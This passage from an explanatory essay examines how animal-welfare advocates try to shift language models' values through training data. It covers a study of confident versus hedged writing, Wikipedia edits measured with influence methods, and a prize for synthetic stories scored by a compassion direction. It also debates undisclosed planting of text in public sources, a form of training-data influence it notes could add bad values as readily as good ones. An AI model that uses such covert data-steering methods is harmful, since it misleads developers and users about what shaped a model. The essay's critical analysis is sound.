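| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
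| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Praise or criticism | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events happening now | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

According to Brazilek and Dunn, the pattern arises because a model learns a position from text that asserts it, whereas a description of a scene teaches the model only about the scene. They advise advocates to write "the animals suffer" rather than "the animals may suffer", and to use words such as "cruelty" and "unjust".

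This explanation fits moral vocabulary but not certainty, which had the largest effect on Llama. Neither passage in the published pair for certainty takes a moral position. One says that sensors have "conclusively confirmed" the presence of a trapped animal, and the other says that preliminary data suggests it.

The style of the test answers may explain the result better. One question, published in the researchers' summary of *Assert, don't describe*, is whether octopus farms are acceptable. The pro-welfare answer calls them "unethical and inhumane" without qualification, while the other answer admits the suffering and then adds a "but". Training on flat, confident sentences could make a model favour answers in the same style, regardless of their content. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge this difference in sentence structure but think the effects are too large for it to be the whole explanation.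 They could test this by training models on equally confident passages in defence of farming. If the models still moved towards the pro-welfare answers, style would be responsible.

Both models also preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions before any of this training. Most of Llama's training sets weakened that preference, including many with a helpful feature. Its score fell from 0.774 before training to 0.688 with the confident passages and 0.496 with the uncertain ones, so confident writing did less damage but didn't make the model more pro-welfare. The high starting scores fit the advocates' view that models have already learned the case for animal welfare and mainly fail to raise it unprompted, although the style of the answers may have inflated these scores too.

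The advice to avoid hedging has a drawback, because ANIMA scores models higher for admitting uncertainty about what animals feel, and "may suffer" is the accurate wording for an oyster or an ant. CaML's own documents also avoided moral argument and still raised ANIMA scores, so moral vocabulary evidently isn't necessary.

### Edits to Wikipedia

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to Wikipedia, including the pages on McDonald's and the African Development Bank. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied 125 of their edits to 115 pages. Gnauck belongs to the group. The study used three methods:

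1. TrackStar, the gradient method from Google DeepMind, compared 36 of the added sections with other sections of the same articles. The additions made up 68 per cent of the top five results for questions about animal welfare, and 52 per cent for other questions about the same companies and people.
2. MAGIC ranked 118 additions and 118 random pieces of Wikipedia after a small Llama model had trained on all of them. The ten most influential texts for the welfare questions were all additions, in each of five runs. For the other questions, about half were.
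3. Separate copies of the model trained on the additions or on the random text. The copy trained on the additions had a perplexity of 8.4 on animal welfare text, compared with 11.9 for the original model. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.)

These results show that training on text about animal welfare helps a model predict text about animal welfare. Almost any writing on the subject would presumably do the same, because the random text used for comparison had nothing to do with animals. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure what a chatbot would say. In her later work with Dunn, Brazilek found that differences in perplexity between writing styles nearly disappeared once the passages shared a vocabulary, so those models had learned vocabulary rather than a view.

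The study nevertheless claims that the edits have already shaped how leading commercial models handle animal welfare. It estimates that the effect in those models would be only two to five times weaker than in the experiments. The estimate rests partly on the claim that developers give Wikipedia extra weight in every known training mix, but Olmo 3's mix gives it less weight. The additions also made up half the texts in the MAGIC experiment, whereas in a commercial model's training data they would be among trillions of other tokens.

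### A prize for stories

CaML and Sentient Futures have also asked the public for training data, with $5,000 in prizes. Visitors to a website type an idea about animal welfare or the sentience of digital minds, and the site does the rest:

1. It checks that the idea is about sentient beings.
2. A language model writes an essay or short story, with a randomly varied style, setting and species, in which AI systems protect non-human beings. An AI might detect distress in animals' calls, for example, or plan corridors between habitats.
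3. A filter removes common signs of AI writing.
4. The site saves the text and gives it a score for compassion.

The score measures how strongly a text activates a direction inside Llama 3.1 8B that the organisers associate with compassion, and the highest-scoring texts win prizes. A high score may not predict how a model would behave after training on the text. Entrants also have a reason to write whatever raises the score, even if it makes the story worse. The organisers plan to collect the best texts into packets for midtraining and offer them to AI laboratories.

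### Who may add values through data

Readers of *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a LessWrong summary of the Wikipedia study, disagreed about whether such campaigns are legitimate. One objected that Wikipedia should describe subjects neutrally and not serve as "a propaganda tool". Another pointed to Wikipedia's rule against recruiting people to influence decisions on the site. Defenders replied that the rule is about swinging disputes between editors and doesn't forbid inviting people to improve articles. One cited the page on Assured Food Standards, a farm certification scheme, which documents animal abuse on certified farms and would be less accurate without it.

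The advocates' best argument is that no training corpus is neutral. A developer who trains on web text without adjusting it also inherits its imbalances, which depend on who had the time, money and desire to write. Companies that sell eggs can publish as much as they like about their products, but hens need people to write on their behalf. Adding sourced facts that anyone can check is a modest way to do that.

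The critics' strongest argument is that any interest group could use the same methods, and many have far more money than CaML. True statements can also mislead if they are chosen selectively. If volunteers add a section on animal welfare to a hundred company pages and nobody adds one on wages, a model trained on those pages may associate the companies with problems in animal welfare but not in wages. The complaint comes from other political directions too. *Wikipedia declares Trump an authoritarian*, published by the partisan outlet Pirate Wires, alleges that an editor with an agenda spread that description of the president and that it then reached ChatGPT.

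CaML shares part of this concern. Brazilek and Tidmarsh warn that techniques for adding good values to a model can also add bad ones. They call for developers to disclose such training and to involve many groups in choosing the values.

Openly offering documents to a developer is the easier method to defend. Brazilek and Tidmarsh believe that some people in the laboratories care about animals but need benchmarks and methods that work at scale. If CaML gives a laboratory a labelled set of documents, the staff can read it, test its effects, turn it down, or tell the public that they used it. A poultry producers' association could make a similar offer, and the laboratory could judge both by the same standards.

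Text planted in public sources without disclosure avoids all these checks. A crawler collects it, and the developer can't tell which pages someone wrote to influence a model. Publishing invented research as if it were real would be the worst version, because it would also deceive human readers. CaML's synthetic documents contain invented research, but CaML released them openly as training data.

The Wikipedia edits fall somewhere in between. The volunteers belong to a named group and cite their sources, and other editors can reverse their edits. But someone reading or reviewing a single page cannot easily tell that it is one of more than a hundred in a campaign, and selective coverage is a problem only across many pages. The volunteers could answer much of this objection by publishing a list of their edits and stating that they hope to influence AI systems.

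Even an open offer leaves out the people who will use the model, many of whom disagree with CaML about animals. A developer could tell them which datasets it had accepted, who wrote them and how they changed the model's answers. It could also choose data with a more limited aim, such as teaching the model to mention the antelopes but leave the decision about the shawl to the buyer. That is easier to justify than teaching it that buying the shawl is wrong.
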